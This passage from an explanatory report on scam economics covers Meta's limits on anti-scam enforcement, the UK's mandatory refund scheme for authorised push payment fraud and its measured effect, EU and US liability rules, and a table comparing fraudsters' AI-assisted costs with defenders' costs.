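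According to other documents, in early 2025 Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions costing more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. Stone said this was a projection and not a hard limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the highest legal risk.

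Some of the neglected work would have been cheap. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages each week, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. At five minutes a report and $6 an hour, answering all the valid reports would cost $2.6 million a year. Even if invalid reports outnumbered valid ones by nine to one, answering every report would cost $26 million a year, against revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024. Stone said Meta has since substantially expanded the number of staff working on scam advertising.

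Liability for users' scam losses could give Meta a financial reason to verify every advertiser. Verification would cost about $2 billion plus as much as $7.9 billion in lost revenue, far more than the expected fines. But Meta calculated that liability rules in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Together with the fines, that would slightly exceed the highest estimate for verification.

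### Who refunds the victim

Since October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to refund victims of APP fraud up to £85,000. Seers, reporting for Reuters in June 2026, described the UK as the only country with such a requirement. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so the receiving bank now has a reason to look for mule accounts.

The refund moves the loss from the customer to the banks, which doesn't prevent fraud directly but should lead banks to spend more on prevention. Frontier Economics, a consultancy hired by the Payment Systems Regulator, tested whether it did. Its *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that APP losses over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement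 scheme* adds that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams, and puts the benefit at £17 million to £29 million after the extra costs to payment firms.

If the £73 million was the only benefit in that calculation, the extra costs were £44 million to £56 million, or 60 to 77 pence for every pound of loss prevented. This ratio is the closest thing to a measured value for the defender's equation. The costs must exclude refunds, which came to more than £200 million a year. The evaluation covers only the first year, and some of the costs of a new system should not recur.

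Total APP losses still rose by 19% in 2025. Which? points to sharp growth in transfers within the same bank and international transfers, which the mandatory scheme does not cover. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), banks refunded 88% of the money in covered cases, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. That implies covered losses of about £240 million a year, roughly two-fifths of the £576.4 million total. Losses within the scheme could therefore have fallen while the total rose, and some fraudsters may have moved to payments outside it.

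Critics of refunds worry that customers will be less careful if they expect their money back, an effect economists call moral hazard. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the reviewers found no evidence of significant moral hazard. However, one year may be too short for customers to change their habits.

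Banks mainly object to paying for fraud that begins on other companies' platforms. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims but are not stopping fraud, and calls on Ofcom, the media regulator, to impose the strongest duties on the largest platforms. UK Finance represents the banks, so it has an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but the fishery argument from earlier gives its position some support. A bank that blocks a payment leaves the scammer free to try another bank's customers, whereas a platform that blocks an ad protects everyone who would have seen it.

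The European Union is moving towards making banks and online platforms share the cost of fraud. In November 2025 its governments and Parliament agreed on a Payment Services Regulation under which banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, and will be liable if their fraud checks were inadequate. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up will have to compensate the bank, which will make ignoring user reports much more expensive. The rules do not apply yet, so nobody has measured their effect.

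American federal law generally requires banks to refund electronic transfers that the customer did not authorise, but not those that a scammer talked the customer into making. The firms in LexisNexis's 2026 survey said they reimbursed 31.2% of scam losses anyway. People who pay a fake shop by credit card are better protected, because they can dispute the charge. If the shop has vanished, its payment processor may have to cover the refund.

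### Attackers' and defenders' costs side by side

| Fraud | Fraudster's cost, with AI | Cost of one check | Cost of a wrongly blocked customer | Cost per dollar of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake review | $24.17 per surviving verified review, 54 cents on an open site | At most 0.1 cents by LLM, 10 cents by a person | Unknown | Unknown (34 cents in the invented case) |
| Fake shop | About $28 per $50 order | About $80 per test purchase | Unknown | Unknown (under 2 cents if the shop cannot replace its account) |
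| Fake endorsement video | $26 per customer, with 20 videos | At least $20 per advertiser | Unknown | Unknown (14 cents to $1.38 in the invented cases) |
| Scripted conversation | $60.80 per $70 payment | Unknown | Unknown | 60–77 pence per pound for UK refund rules, all APP fraud |

The column for wrongly blocked customers is empty. Platforms and banks could fill much of it from their own records by tracking what reviewers, sellers and cardholders did in the year after a mistaken block.

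The only measured result in the last column, for the British rules, also needs care because the scams those rules prevented took about £2,100 each on average. A bank's costs for investigating a claim and holding a suspicious payment do not fall in proportion to the sum, so preventing a $70 theft in the same way would probably cost more than the amount stolen.
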